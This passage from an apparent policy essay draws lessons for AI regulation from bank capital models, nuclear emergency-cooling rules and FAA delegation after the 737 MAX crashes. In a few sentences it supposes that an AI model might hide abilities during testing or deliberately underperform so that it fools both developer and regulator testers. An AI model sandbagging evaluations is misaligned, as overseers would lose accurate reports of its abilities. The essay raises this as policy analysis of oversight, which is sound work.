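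This casts some doubt on Schuett and colleagues' assumption about AI that regulators are better at judging a firm's practices than at writing detailed rules. German supervisors judged the banks' models and approved them, but they examined hundreds of models one at a time, which made a consistent bias hard to see. The researchers could see it because they had every bank's data together.

However, the researchers doubt that supervisors would have solved the problem by writing the models themselves, because banks would have changed their behaviour to suit the new models and made them less accurate. The researchers favour simpler rules that leave less to discretion. They make no claim about whether the reform did more harm than good. The banks that adopted it increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others, which presumably benefited some borrowers.

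Risk predictions are easier to check in banking than in AI, because companies default often enough for researchers to compare a prediction of 1.8% with an outcome of 2.6%. If an AI developer put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in ten million when it was really one in a hundred thousand, decades of records might not reveal the error.

### A floor under the banks' models

Bank regulators responded by limiting how far banks could rely on their own models. In December 2017 the Basel Committee, the international body that sets bank capital standards, completed a package that included an "output floor". A bank may still use its own models, but they cannot reduce its total requirement below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. If the standard method calls for €100 million of capital, the bank needs at least €72.5 million, even if its own models produce a lower figure. Euromoney's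 *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed* reported that disagreement over the level of the floor delayed the package by a year. Under the timetable published by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, the floor rises from 50% in 2023 to 72.5% in 2028.

Unlike the floor in the worked example, this floor rises and falls with the riskiness of the bank's loans, as measured by the standard method. Regulators therefore need their own way to measure risk, but it can be much cruder than the banks' models. For AI, the floor could be a minimum cost of defeating a model's safeguards.

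The floor leaves banks some room to understate risk. In the German data, the average risk weight, which determines the capital a loan needs, was 49% under the banks' models, roughly 80% of the average of about 62% for loans under the standard method. These were different loans, so the comparison is rough, but a floor of 72.5% might not have corrected much of the under-reporting. The Basel Committee's figures suggest that the floor will affect almost a quarter of banks worldwide by 2028, according to *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*.

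Banks and some of their supervisors still disagree about the output floor. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) reported that the full floor would raise European banks' risk charges by 8% on average by 2033. France's banking supervisor wants permanent changes to the floor, but its Finnish and Dutch counterparts are resisting, according to *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (Wilkes, 2026). *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, reported a senior French official's argument that supervisors have already dealt with the problem by reviewing and repairing the banks' models.

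Behn and colleagues report that the European Central Bank's review involved about 100 staff and more than 200 on-site examinations. If the French official is right, a regulator with enough in-house expertise could relax the floor. The worked example supports the same conclusion, because a fixed limit helps a regulator less when it has its own accurate estimates.

American regulators want to go further for some risks. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), issued in March with two other agencies, would stop the largest banks from using their own models to set capital for loans. Banks could still use their models for market risk, the risk of losses on traded assets when prices move. According to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), banks would need a supervisor's approval to do so and would have to show that the models were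 robust for each trading desk.

The agencies may have had several reasons for treating the two risks differently, but the difference that matters for AI is how soon a supervisor can tell whether a model works. Prices move every day, so a trading model's errors show up quickly, while a loan may take years to go bad. By the same logic, developers should have more freedom over safeguards whose failures show up quickly, such as a filter that blocks too many harmless requests, than over safeguards against rare disasters.

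### What shapes a developer's bias

In the worked example b is a given number, but in practice it depends largely on who is harmed when a safeguard fails. If a hijacked AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer may leave, so the developer has a commercial reason to prevent it. The victims of a biological weapon would mostly not be its customers, while customers blocked by a strict biology filter complain straight away. A developer may therefore deserve wide discretion over one safeguard and very little over another, even though it knows the model equally well in both cases.

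Liability narrows the gap by making developers pay for harm to strangers. It works best when the harm is moderate and the cause is clear. A company worth $100 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of damage can lose at most a tenth of that amount. Ball's plan would remove part of this pressure from certified developers, so the private bodies' standards would have to replace it.

Companies also want a good reputation, which published comparisons such as FAR.AI's can damage. But a company may be able to improve its reputation without doing much. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter environmental laws, though only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. Most of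 the leading American AI developers signed the White House accord, so if people react the same way to AI, the accord could reduce demand for legislation even if it changes little inside the companies.

Many people who work on safety at AI companies care about it for its own sake, and they can argue against a launch, resign or alert officials. But their influence depends partly on their employer, as the disputed dismissals at OpenAI showed, and staff who own shares gain when a launch goes well. Legal duties on the company could support its safety staff. In *Regulation as Delegation*, Bamberger (2006) looks to administrative law for ways to hold firms accountable when a regulator has left decisions to them. Government agencies usually have to give reasons that a court can review, and a legislature could require the same of a developer that sets its own safeguards.

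Competition has the opposite effect, because pressure from rivals, which Anthropic cited when it narrowed its promise to pause, increases b. The worked example omits this pressure because it has only one developer. A floor that binds every developer would reduce the pressure and therefore b, a benefit the table's figures do not include.

A regulator setting such a floor would still need a rough estimate of the bias, which developers are unlikely to volunteer. The German study suggests a way to get one. Regulators could ask several developers to assess the same model's safeguards and compare the owner's figures with its rivals'. The rivals might exaggerate the weaknesses, so it would help to include some assessors with nothing at stake. If the owner's estimates were consistently more favourable than theirs, and later attacks proved the owner wrong, the regulator could estimate the bias without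 understanding the model as well as its developer does.

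## Nuclear regulation: checking the vendors' calculations

A regulator that distrusts a firm's calculations can redo them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this for some of the most important reactor accident calculations. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), relied heavily on the computer models of the reactor manufacturers, known in the industry as vendors. The change followed a public dispute in the early 1970s over whether a reactor's emergency cooling would work.

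### A safety system nobody had tried

The core of a typical American power reactor holds the fuel in tens of thousands of thin metal tubes, and water flowing between them carries the heat away. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, the chain reaction stops, but the radioactive material in the fuel still gives off enough heat to melt it. The emergency core cooling system then has to flood the core within a minute or so.

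Until the mid-1960s the AEC relied on the containment building to hold in radioactivity whatever happened. As reactors grew, its advisers realised that a molten core might breach the building, so public safety came to depend on the emergency cooling. In 1966 the AEC set up a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government laboratory funded by the AEC. Six of the other members came from industry and five from laboratories and research institutes. Ergen warned that this membership might make the report too optimistic, according to *Containing the Atom*, the NRC's official history of the period. The report expressed confidence in the existing systems and asked for more research.

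The vendors saw little need for the research. In February 1968 they told officials that they had enough information for their current designs. The AEC later pressed them to pay for more of the work, and after one meeting an official had the impression that the vendors thought whoever had raised the questions should pay to answer them.

The AEC was slow to find the answers itself. It was building a reactor in Idaho called LOFT (for "loss of fluid test"), in which researchers would break a pipe on purpose. The original plan was to run tests with nuclear fuel in 1971, but by early 1970 the AEC did not expect any before late 1974. The AEC had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and it wanted money for breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use. Its yearly spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about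 $23 million between 1968 and 1971. The vendors' claim to know enough went largely untested, partly because the government had other priorities.

### Nine inches of core

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four preliminary tests on a small model reactor. Its electrically heated core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

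The model was a poor copy of a real reactor. It had one cooling loop, where commercial plants have two to four, and this gave the water an easier way out, so the tests did not show that a real system would fail. But the computer programs used to predict such accidents, known as codes, had predicted this one incorrectly, and codes of the same kind supplied most of the evidence that real systems would work.

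Experiments at Oak Ridge contradicted the vendors more directly. The vendors claimed that the cladding, the zirconium alloy tubes around the fuel, would hold below 2,700°F (about 1,480°C). Oak Ridge found it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F. Brittle tubes can shatter, and the core may then collapse into a heap that water cannot flow through. Industry experiments had also indicated the tubes would swell by no more than 60%, while Oak Ridge found they might swell by more than 100%. Government scientists had learned more than the vendors about how the tubes would fail, even though the vendors no doubt knew their own designs best.

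The AEC made poor use of this. It tried to keep the Idaho results from the public. The NRC's short history of nuclear regulation acknowledges that the agency even tried to keep them from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 the AEC cancelled funding for the Oak Ridge experiments. The same month it issued interim criteria for emergency cooling, before a task force under Stephen Hanauer, a former professor of nuclear engineering, had finished examining the codes. The criteria set a limit of 2,300°F for the cladding, and vendors would use their own codes to show that it stayed below that.

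According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), the AEC said it wanted to immediately apply what it had learned from recent tests and design changes. The official history concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons. More than fifty plant applications were under review, and the AEC wanted to reassure the boards that would decide on them.

### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

In December 1971, one of those boards, which was considering the Indian Point 2 reactor north of New York City, announced that it did not have enough information to grant a licence. The AEC had just opened a national hearing on the criteria, and the hearing began taking evidence in January 1972. The foreword to *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American vendors, eighteen electricity companies and a coalition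 of sixty citizens' groups. Daniel Ford, an economist in his twenties, and Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, prepared the technical case for the citizens' groups.

The critics' best evidence came from the AEC's own experts. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, written soon afterwards and sympathetic to the critics, draws on the transcripts. Morris Rosen, who headed the AEC branch that analysed how reactor systems perform, and his deputy, Robert Colmar, had objected to the interim criteria before the AEC issued them. They argued that the vendors' codes could not predict performance well enough to provide a clear basis for licensing. A meeting record that the NRC holds shows that Rosen also doubted the codes could predict what would follow a large break in the pipe that returns cooled water to the reactor. Colmar testified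 that he had first noticed problems with emergency cooling in early 1970, while correcting Westinghouse's misinterpretation of its own computer programs. Westinghouse was the largest American vendor, so his testimony counts against the premise that firms know their own products best.

Norman Lauben, a member of Hanauer's task force, testified that if a single variable were 20% lower, a system that met the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses thought a difference of that size was within the uncertainty of measurement. Hanauer disagreed with Lauben about whether the criteria were cautious enough, but conceded under questioning that Lauben understood that part of the problem better than he did. P. L. Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist, then read out the names of 28 colleagues in the laboratories and at headquarters who shared his doubts.

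Disagreeing could damage a career. Rosen lost his post in January 1972 and moved to an advisory one, and Colmar asked for a transfer. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the AEC's main contractor in Idaho, testified that headquarters had inhibited free discussion of safety in the laboratory's reports. He later lost his job as manager, though the AEC's side denied that this was a reprisal. Milton Shaw, who ran both reactor development and safety research at the AEC, defended the interim criteria but could not name any document he had consulted when writing his testimony.

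The government therefore had much of the expertise it needed in 1971, but the people with that expertise did not make the decision. Kendall told the hearing that the trouble with the Oak Ridge scientists was "that they are not heard", not that they lacked knowledge.

Kendall shows how much an outsider can learn. When he began, he was unsure of the most basic differences between the two main types of water-cooled reactor. A few months later he visited Oak Ridge to ask whether he was using its data properly, and a senior manager there reported that he was. In August 1972 he withstood nearly two weeks of cross-examination. Westinghouse's lawyer announced that he would test Kendall on 24 technical disciplines but stopped after two. This fits Collins and Evans's view that people can judge technical work without being able to do it. But Kendall was already a professor of physics, and he depended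 on experiments that only the laboratories could run.

### What the commissioners decided

All the vendors except General Electric asked the AEC to weaken the interim criteria. On 28 December 1973 the commissioners tightened them slightly instead. The rule is still in force as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, usually cited as 10 CFR 50.46. The owner has to calculate what would happen in a range of pipe breaks, including the worst, and show that:

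- the cladding never gets hotter than 2,200°F (1,204°C);
- no part of it oxidises through more than 17% of its thickness;
- the reaction between metal and steam produces no more than 1% of the hydrogen it would if all the cladding around the fuel reacted;
- the core keeps a shape that water can cool, and stays cool for as long as its radioactivity requires.

Appendix K specified how to do the calculation. For example, vendors had to use a particular equation for the heat that zirconium gives off when it reacts with steam, and to assume that the steam never ran short.

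In *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria*, Hache and Chung (2001) used the hearing records to trace where the limits came from. Oak Ridge researchers had heated cladding tubes in steam, plunged them into water, cut them into short rings and squeezed the rings until they broke. At about 135°C, roughly the boiling point of the pressurised water refilling the core, the tubes lost all their flexibility once brittle layers made up about 44% of the original wall. The AEC's staff first proposed that figure as the limit, then replaced it with the 17% limit on oxidation, which was slightly stricter when combined with the required equation.

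In other tests, hot tubes had survived sudden cooling. The commissioners found these results reassuring but didn't rely on them, because that would assume a detailed knowledge of events in the core "that we do not believe is justified". They asked for metal that would keep some flexibility, so that it could withstand forces nobody could calculate. In the early 1980s, Japanese researchers repeated the cooling tests with the tubes held fixed at both ends, as parts of a real core might hold them. The fixed tubes failed much more easily than free ones, but the 17% limit still seemed to protect them.

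The commissioners set a sound limit by allowing for what neither they nor the vendors knew. An AI regulator could similarly require safeguards strong enough to work even if a model had hidden some of its abilities during testing.

But Kendall, a critic at the time, called the staff's draft, which the commissioners essentially adopted, largely cosmetic. In autumn 1972, halfway through the hearings, the AEC had also told its local boards to disregard the cooling question and go ahead with licensing seventeen new plants. *No Undue Risk*, the NRC's history of safety improvements, is more favorable to the final rule. It reports that some designers made significant changes to their fuel assemblies and that one utility closed an older plant rather than upgrade it. The NRC is not neutral about its own rules, but these effects would be surprising if the rule's changes had been only cosmetic.

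Congress broke up the AEC soon afterwards. In January 1975 the NRC took over regulation, and another agency took over the promotion of nuclear power. The law requires the NRC to have a research office devoted to safety.

### More freedom after better tests

LOFT finally ran its main tests in the late 1970s and 1980s. INL's *Proving the Principle*, a history of the Idaho laboratory, explains that LOFT was meant to check the codes so that regulators could use them with confidence. These tests and other research suggested that calculations under Appendix K overestimated fuel temperatures, often by a wide margin.

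In 1988 the NRC let owners either keep using Appendix K or calculate what would realistically happen, estimate the uncertainty, and show a high probability of staying within the limits. The limits did not change. Owners must also report errors in their models to the NRC, within 30 days if an error shifts the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F.

The nuclear regulators imposed a rigid method when nobody knew enough to trust a realistic one, and relaxed that requirement after fifteen years of research. Schuett and colleagues recommend the opposite order for AI, with principles first and rules later. A realistic calculation is harder to check than a prescribed one, so the NRC's own experts had more difficult work to do after the change.

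The 2,200°F limit has lasted for more than fifty years, and challenging it is slow. In November 2009 a member of the public, Mark Leyse, petitioned the NRC to lower it, citing experiments in which the reaction with steam had run out of control at lower temperatures. The NRC denied the petition in January 2021 because it found that he had not presented enough new information. The NRC's notice, *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature* (2021), mentions that higher-priority work had left the agency with limited resources for answering public comments.

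Changes in fuel may challenge the limit more than petitions do. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026) notes that the temperature and oxidation limits were stand-ins for the real aim of keeping the core in a shape that water can cool. The industry now wants to get more energy from each fuel rod before replacing it, but heavily used fuel can break into fragments and escape from a burst tube, a risk that a limit based on the tube alone may not cover.

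### Running the numbers again

In a confirmatory analysis, NRC analysts simulate an accident that the applicant has already simulated. They model the plant's pipes, pumps, valves and fuel in their own computer code and compare the results with the applicant's. If the peak temperatures differ, the NRC asks why. The NRC does not repeat every calculation, but an applicant cannot be sure which ones it will repeat.

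In *Thermal-Hydraulic Five-Year Research Plan*, a memo from the NRC's most senior staff official to its commissioners, Taylor (1996) argued that the NRC needed its own codes and its own people to use them, because suitable tools did not exist outside the nuclear industry and firms inside it had an inherent conflict of interest.

In 1996 the NRC had four such codes. Two were for pressurised-water reactors, with RELAP5 handling small breaks and a version of TRAC handling large ones, and two were for boiling-water reactors. Three national laboratories and a university maintained them, and the NRC later combined them into one code, TRACE. The manager of TRACE's development told the NRC's advisers that version 5.0 was among the most heavily assessed codes the agency had ever sponsored. Even so, the NRC checks whether TRACE suits each new problem. *Applicability of TRACE/PARCS to MELLLA+ BWR ATWS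 Analyses* (Yarsky, 2011) did this for accidents in which a boiling-water reactor running at up to 120% of its originally licensed power fails to shut down when it should.

Taylor's plan describes a "user effect", in which different people run the same computer code on the same accident and get significantly different answers. The skill of running the code is a clear case of tacit knowledge, so a regulator that borrowed a vendor's software could not count on getting the vendor's results.

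The skill is expensive to keep. Taylor budgeted $6.6 million a year for this one field, including experiments at three universities. He admitted that until recently the NRC had had little or no in-house capability to assess reactors independently, because contractors had done the work. Funding had declined once the revised cooling rule was in place, and when vendors brought forward new designs, the NRC had to rebuild its expertise quickly, which was very costly. It had hired four engineers in the previous four months. Taylor thought good researchers would stay only if they had stable funding and creative work, not just old code to maintain.

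American law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget through fees on the industry, and in 2025 its standard rate was more than $300 per hour of staff time. These fees give applicants a reason to complain about thorough reviews, but they also mean the regulator doesn't have to rely on taxpayers to match the industry's resources.

The NRC's calculations are only partly independent of the vendors'. Both test their codes against many of the same experiments, so a gap in the data can mislead them both. The NRC has also linked TRACE to BISON, a fuel code that belongs to the Department of Energy, whose duties include supporting nuclear power. But an independent analyst could still catch a vendor's misreading of its own code, as Colmar did in 1970.

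### The British method

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) specifies much less. A nuclear site's operator writes the safety case, and ONR's inspectors judge it against its published Safety Assessment Principles. The principles do not bind the operator, which may use a different method if it can show that the method works. British law requires the operator to keep reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

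ONR's principles do, however, set numerical targets for risk. For accidents that would kill 100 people or more, the limit is one in 100,000 per year for a whole site and the objective is one in ten million. Buhl and colleagues used the one in ten million figure in their hypothetical AI safety case, but for an event with ten times as many deaths.

The table shows who performs each of the three tasks.

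| Task | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding acceptable risk | NRC, under a broad law | Parliament sets the duty and ONR the numerical targets |
| Specifying safeguards | NRC sets performance limits and some methods; the vendor designs the system | Operator |
| Judging whether they suffice | NRC, sometimes with its own calculations | ONR's inspectors, who can commission outside analysis |

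Neither country lets the firm decide how much risk is acceptable or whether its safeguards are good enough. The two countries differ mainly in who specifies the safeguards.

Britain leaves that task to operators, but it still has to employ experts. In the late 2000s, as the government was planning a new generation of reactors, its nuclear inspectorate could not recruit enough inspectors. The inspectorate belonged to a larger safety agency and had to offer civil service pay, while the industry paid experienced engineers more. Tim Stone, a government adviser, reviewed the inspectorate in 2008 and recommended making it more independent, with greater freedom over pay and staffing. Its successor, ONR, began work in 2011 and became a separate public corporation in 2014. It charges almost all of its costs to the firms it regulates. The shortage was a problem of pay, which the government could fix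 without changing how it regulated.

### Losing expertise

American policy has recently moved the other way. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. It also requires caps on the hourly fees the NRC can recover for a review, and staff cuts, although teams that license new reactors may grow. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, which first warned about core melting in 1966, must shrink to the minimum the law allows.

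Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners that June, and another resigned during the summer. The Financial Times reported later in 2025 that almost 200 of the NRC's workforce of a little under 3,000 had left since January. It is unclear from that total how many of them could run TRACE or spot a weak argument in a vendor's report. If many could, Taylor's experience in the 1990s suggests that replacing them will be slow and expensive. Shorter deadlines could also leave the remaining analysts less time for their own calculations, which would make the NRC depend more on the vendors' figures.

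The order's supporters reasonably complain that reviews had become slow and costly, which can prevent the construction of reactors that would replace coal plants. But a regulator with fewer experts may well take longer, because reviewers who do not understand a calculation have to ask more questions about it.

### How far the comparison holds

The AEC started with an advantage that AI regulators do not have. It had spent a quarter of a century developing reactors, and its laboratories were doing the experiments that proved the vendors wrong. Rosen and Rittenhouse already worked for the government or its contractors. Companies developed frontier AI, so a government has to recruit people like them from outside. The AEC's close involvement was also a drawback, because it wanted the industry to succeed and disregarded those same experts when their findings were inconvenient. A government that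 hopes to win an AI race could be tempted to do the same.

Reactors also change slowly. In 1996 the NRC was still using codes whose basis was 20 to 30 years old, and they were clumsy but usable. Tests of AI models go out of date much faster, so an AI regulator would need to keep renewing its tools, without the lapse that the NRC allowed once the cooling rule was settled.

The biggest difference is that the NRC can simulate an accident that has never happened, because the flow of water and heat follows known physical laws. Nobody has a code that predicts what a frontier model will do, so the only way to find out is to run it. This makes checking easier in one respect. No regulator could break the main pipe of a working power station to see what happened, but a tester with access can attack the actual model thousands of times without doing harm if the test environment is secure. For AI, a confirmatory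 analysis would repeat the developer's tests on the actual model with the regulator's own prompts and tools. It could catch a misconfigured test like the one behind OpenAI's wrong HealthBench scores, but it would help less with a model that deliberately underperforms, since the same behaviour could fool both sets of testers.

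## Aviation regulation: delegating checks to manufacturers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets safety standards for aircraft, but American law lets it delegate much of the checking to manufacturers. For most of an aircraft's design, the manufacturer's own engineers decide on the FAA's behalf whether it meets the standards. American and British nuclear regulators make that decision themselves. Defenders of the FAA's approach cite commercial aviation's long safety record, while critics cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people within five months.

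### How an aircraft gets its certificate

A new airliner model needs a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets FAA rules. The National Academies' *Improving Aircraft Safety* described the process in 1980. The FAA and the manufacturer first agree which rules apply and how the company will show it has met them. Over several years, the company designs the aircraft, tests it and submits the results. A board of senior FAA managers meets perhaps four to six times to settle the main issues. Once the board is satisfied with the work so far, FAA pilots begin their own test flights. If everything complies, the FAA issues the certificate.

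The FAA could not review every document needed to certify an airliner. Lockheed estimated that certifying a wide-body airliner required submitting about 300,000 drawings and changes and 2,000 engineering reports. Boeing expected to have about 4,000 engineers working on its 767 at the busiest point, while an FAA project team had 20 to 30 people, most of whom also had other duties. The law therefore allows the FAA to delegate checks to designees. In 1980 these were senior engineers, typically with 15 to 20 years' experience, whom the company nominated and the FAA appointed individually. They had to apply the rules as an FAA employee would, although the company still paid them.

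In 2005 the FAA introduced the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which delegates checks to a whole organisation. The company staffs a unit with employees it picks and manages their work, and the FAA supervises the unit. Boeing has had an ODA since 2009. European regulators use similar approaches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* (2019).

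### Warnings in 1980 and 1993

In May 1979 an engine fell off an American Airlines DC-10 in Chicago, and the crash killed 273 people. In response, the government set up the panel that wrote *Improving Aircraft Safety*. The panel had 13 experts under George Low, a former senior NASA official, according to Time's *A blue-ribbon panel finds air-safety agency short on skills*.

The panel found that the industry's engineers were more competent and up to date than the FAA's. It thought designs were satisfactory "largely because of the proficiency of the companies and the designee system". FAA staff asked good questions, but the questions helped mainly because company engineers could notice what they had missed as they explained the design. The staff usually gave the final stacks of reports only a cursory review.

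Some of the panel's evidence favours the companies. In the 1970s the FAA proposed three rules on fire, smoke and toxic fumes in cabins. It withdrew them in 1977 because research had shown that laboratory experiments bore little resemblance to real aircraft fires. Meanwhile, manufacturers had voluntarily started using some materials that were more fire-resistant.

But commercial rivalry also affected what companies said about safety rules. According to FAA staff, Boeing and Douglas both resisted a rule on stopping distances, Boeing because it would disadvantage the 757 against the Douglas DC-9-80, and Douglas because it would disadvantage the DC-9-80 against Boeing's 737. A rule that applied equally to all three aircraft would have resolved both complaints.

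The panel still called the designee system "indispensable". It expected professional pride, the manufacturer's interest in safe aircraft and FAA supervision to limit conflicts of interest. It also relied on FAA staff to make the most important decisions themselves, including whether to approve each analysis of the effects of possible failures, each test proposal and the flight manual.

To make those decisions well, the FAA needed better engineers. The panel recommended a central engineering organisation, starting with 20 to 30 specialists, to review each design at key stages. It thought such a team could judge a wing by asking probing questions and examining a small sample of data, without knowing every drawing. The agency had once employed engineers that skilled, and two of its employees had written one of the earliest books on flutter, a dangerous vibration in aircraft.

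Thirteen years later, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the problem had grown. Its *Aircraft Certification* (1993) concluded that the FAA had not ensured that its staff were effectively involved in certification. Mead (1993), GAO's director for transport issues, told a House subcommittee in *Aircraft Certification* that the FAA had delegated 95% of the certification work on the Boeing 747-400, certified in 1989, compared with 70% to 75% in the early 1980s.

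FAA engineers did not understand the 747-400's flight management system, which runs the aircraft's navigation and monitors other systems, so they let Boeing's designees approve all of it. They also knew little about ten other systems, including the brakes, and delegated key analyses that the FAA had reserved for its own staff on earlier projects. The 1980 panel had counted on the FAA to keep these decisions.

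The number of designees also grew much faster than the number of officials. The last row of the table comes from a later review of Boeing alone. It counts everyone in the FAA's office for Boeing and in Boeing's ODA unit, so it is only roughly comparable with the other rows.

| | FAA staff | Manufacturers' designees | Designees per FAA employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980, large airliners | 89 | 299 | 3 |
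| 1992, large airliners | 117 | 1,287 | 11 |
| 2019, Boeing only | 45 | About 1,500 | 33 |

Much of the skills gap resulted from how the FAA treated its staff. Only one of the twelve engineers responsible for approving aircraft software in Seattle and Los Angeles attended a software course between 1990 and 1992. In one Seattle branch, the share of engineers with at least six years' certification experience fell from 58% in 1987 to about 17% in 1993. Engineers who wanted promotion had to leave the certification unit. The FAA had also filled only eight posts for in-house specialists. One of these specialists learned from an industry contact, not from his colleagues, that Boeing's proposed design for the 777 left out devices that stop cracks from spreading.

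The FAA responded by issuing new guidance on what it should do itself, providing more training and, by July 1996, adding two specialists. GAO then recorded its recommendations as implemented.

Mead's testimony also contains good evidence for delegation. Officials identified the cause of 122 accidents between 1983 and 1992 that destroyed an airliner or damaged it beyond economic repair. Failures of design, systems or structure caused 16 of them, and flight crew errors caused 84. The 747-400 had not had such an accident, even though FAA engineers had not understood some of its systems. Mead largely credited the manufacturers and said it was unclear how much the FAA's staff added. In 2004 GAO's *Aviation Safety* again found inconsistent supervision of designees, but could not directly link it to specific safety problems.

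### What the software did

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than its predecessor's and were positioned differently, which changed how it handled. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. This software could push the nose down without a pilot's command by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail.

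Boeing originally designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns. During flight tests, it extended the system to low speeds because the aircraft did not behave acceptably as it approached a stall (a loss of lift when the nose is too high). The low-speed version was much more aggressive. Yet MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots pulled it back up.

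A faulty reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 28 October 2018. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit worked out how to cut power to the stabiliser, and the aircraft landed safely. The next day, a different crew faced the same fault on the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another faulty reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing 157 people.

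### What Boeing told the FAA

Two investigations examined what the FAA had known. Twenty-eight specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, led by a former chairman of the American accident investigation board, produced the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) drew on about 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the 2019 review had already found many of the same weaknesses in the FAA's oversight.

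The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had described it in fragments to FAA groups that were not in contact with one another. The MAX was a new version of an old aircraft, so many of its documents were revisions of older ones, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. Boeing did not update some of the documents when it extended MCAS to low speeds. It sent the FAA a summary of its hazard analysis only when official test flights were about to begin, too late to influence the design. Important assumptions behind the analysis remained in Boeing's internal papers.

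In January 2017, less than two months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the agency to remove MCAS from draft material on pilot training. His email, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published, reminded the FAA that Boeing would not cover the system in its manual or computer-based training. The FAA group that decided what training pilots needed did not fully understand what MCAS did. Federal prosecutors later charged Forkner with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him how the system had changed.

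In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing told neither the FAA nor its customers. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called this inexcusable but acknowledged that no rule required the company to share the test result.

### Who could have understood it

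More disclosure would have helped only if the FAA had staff who could use it. The office that supervised Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers. It assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some of them were new to the work. The FAA originally kept responsibility for reviewing the safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated it to Boeing.

The agency's own guidance was also poor. It told test pilots to allow for a delay before responding to some malfunctions, often taken as one second to recognise the problem and three to react. Boeing assumed this four-second delay in its design. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser just over one degree in that time, which should have been easy for a pilot to correct.

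The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the figures. The three-second assumption dated from decades earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. NASA had found that airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even to problems they expected, and FAA studies of private pilots had found delays of many seconds or even minutes. As in the dispute over reactor cooling, government researchers had better evidence than the standard reflected.

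Another weakness was in the arithmetic. Boeing had to show that the probability of a hazardous MCAS failure was no more than one in ten million. It multiplied the probability of the failure by one in a thousand because the aircraft would rarely be in certain flying conditions, so the system itself had to meet a target of only one in ten thousand. The review noted that this was not a standard industry approach. An official who had compared several manufacturers' analyses might have noticed it without knowing MCAS as well as Boeing did.

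House investigators found that Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Even if a company as a whole knows its product best, the person who signs off the design may not.

The international reviewers believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Because they already knew the outcome, they may have overestimated what busy engineers would have noticed. But an experienced reviewer would normally ask what happens when a sensor fails, and could see why one sensor was too few without having written the software.

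### Who was free to object

In 2016, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company about faulty sensor data and MCAS activating repeatedly. According to the House investigators, Boeing either dismissed these concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly, and the employee did not pass them on to the FAA.

Three years earlier, an authorised representative had agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system. Boeing hoped this would avoid stricter certification requirements and extra pilot training. The company was under great financial pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo.

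Boeing's procedures discouraged staff from going to the FAA. Members of the ODA unit had to try to resolve a problem within the unit before involving FAA experts. They could contact the FAA with some technical questions, but had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on unit members, which the FAA's rules forbade.

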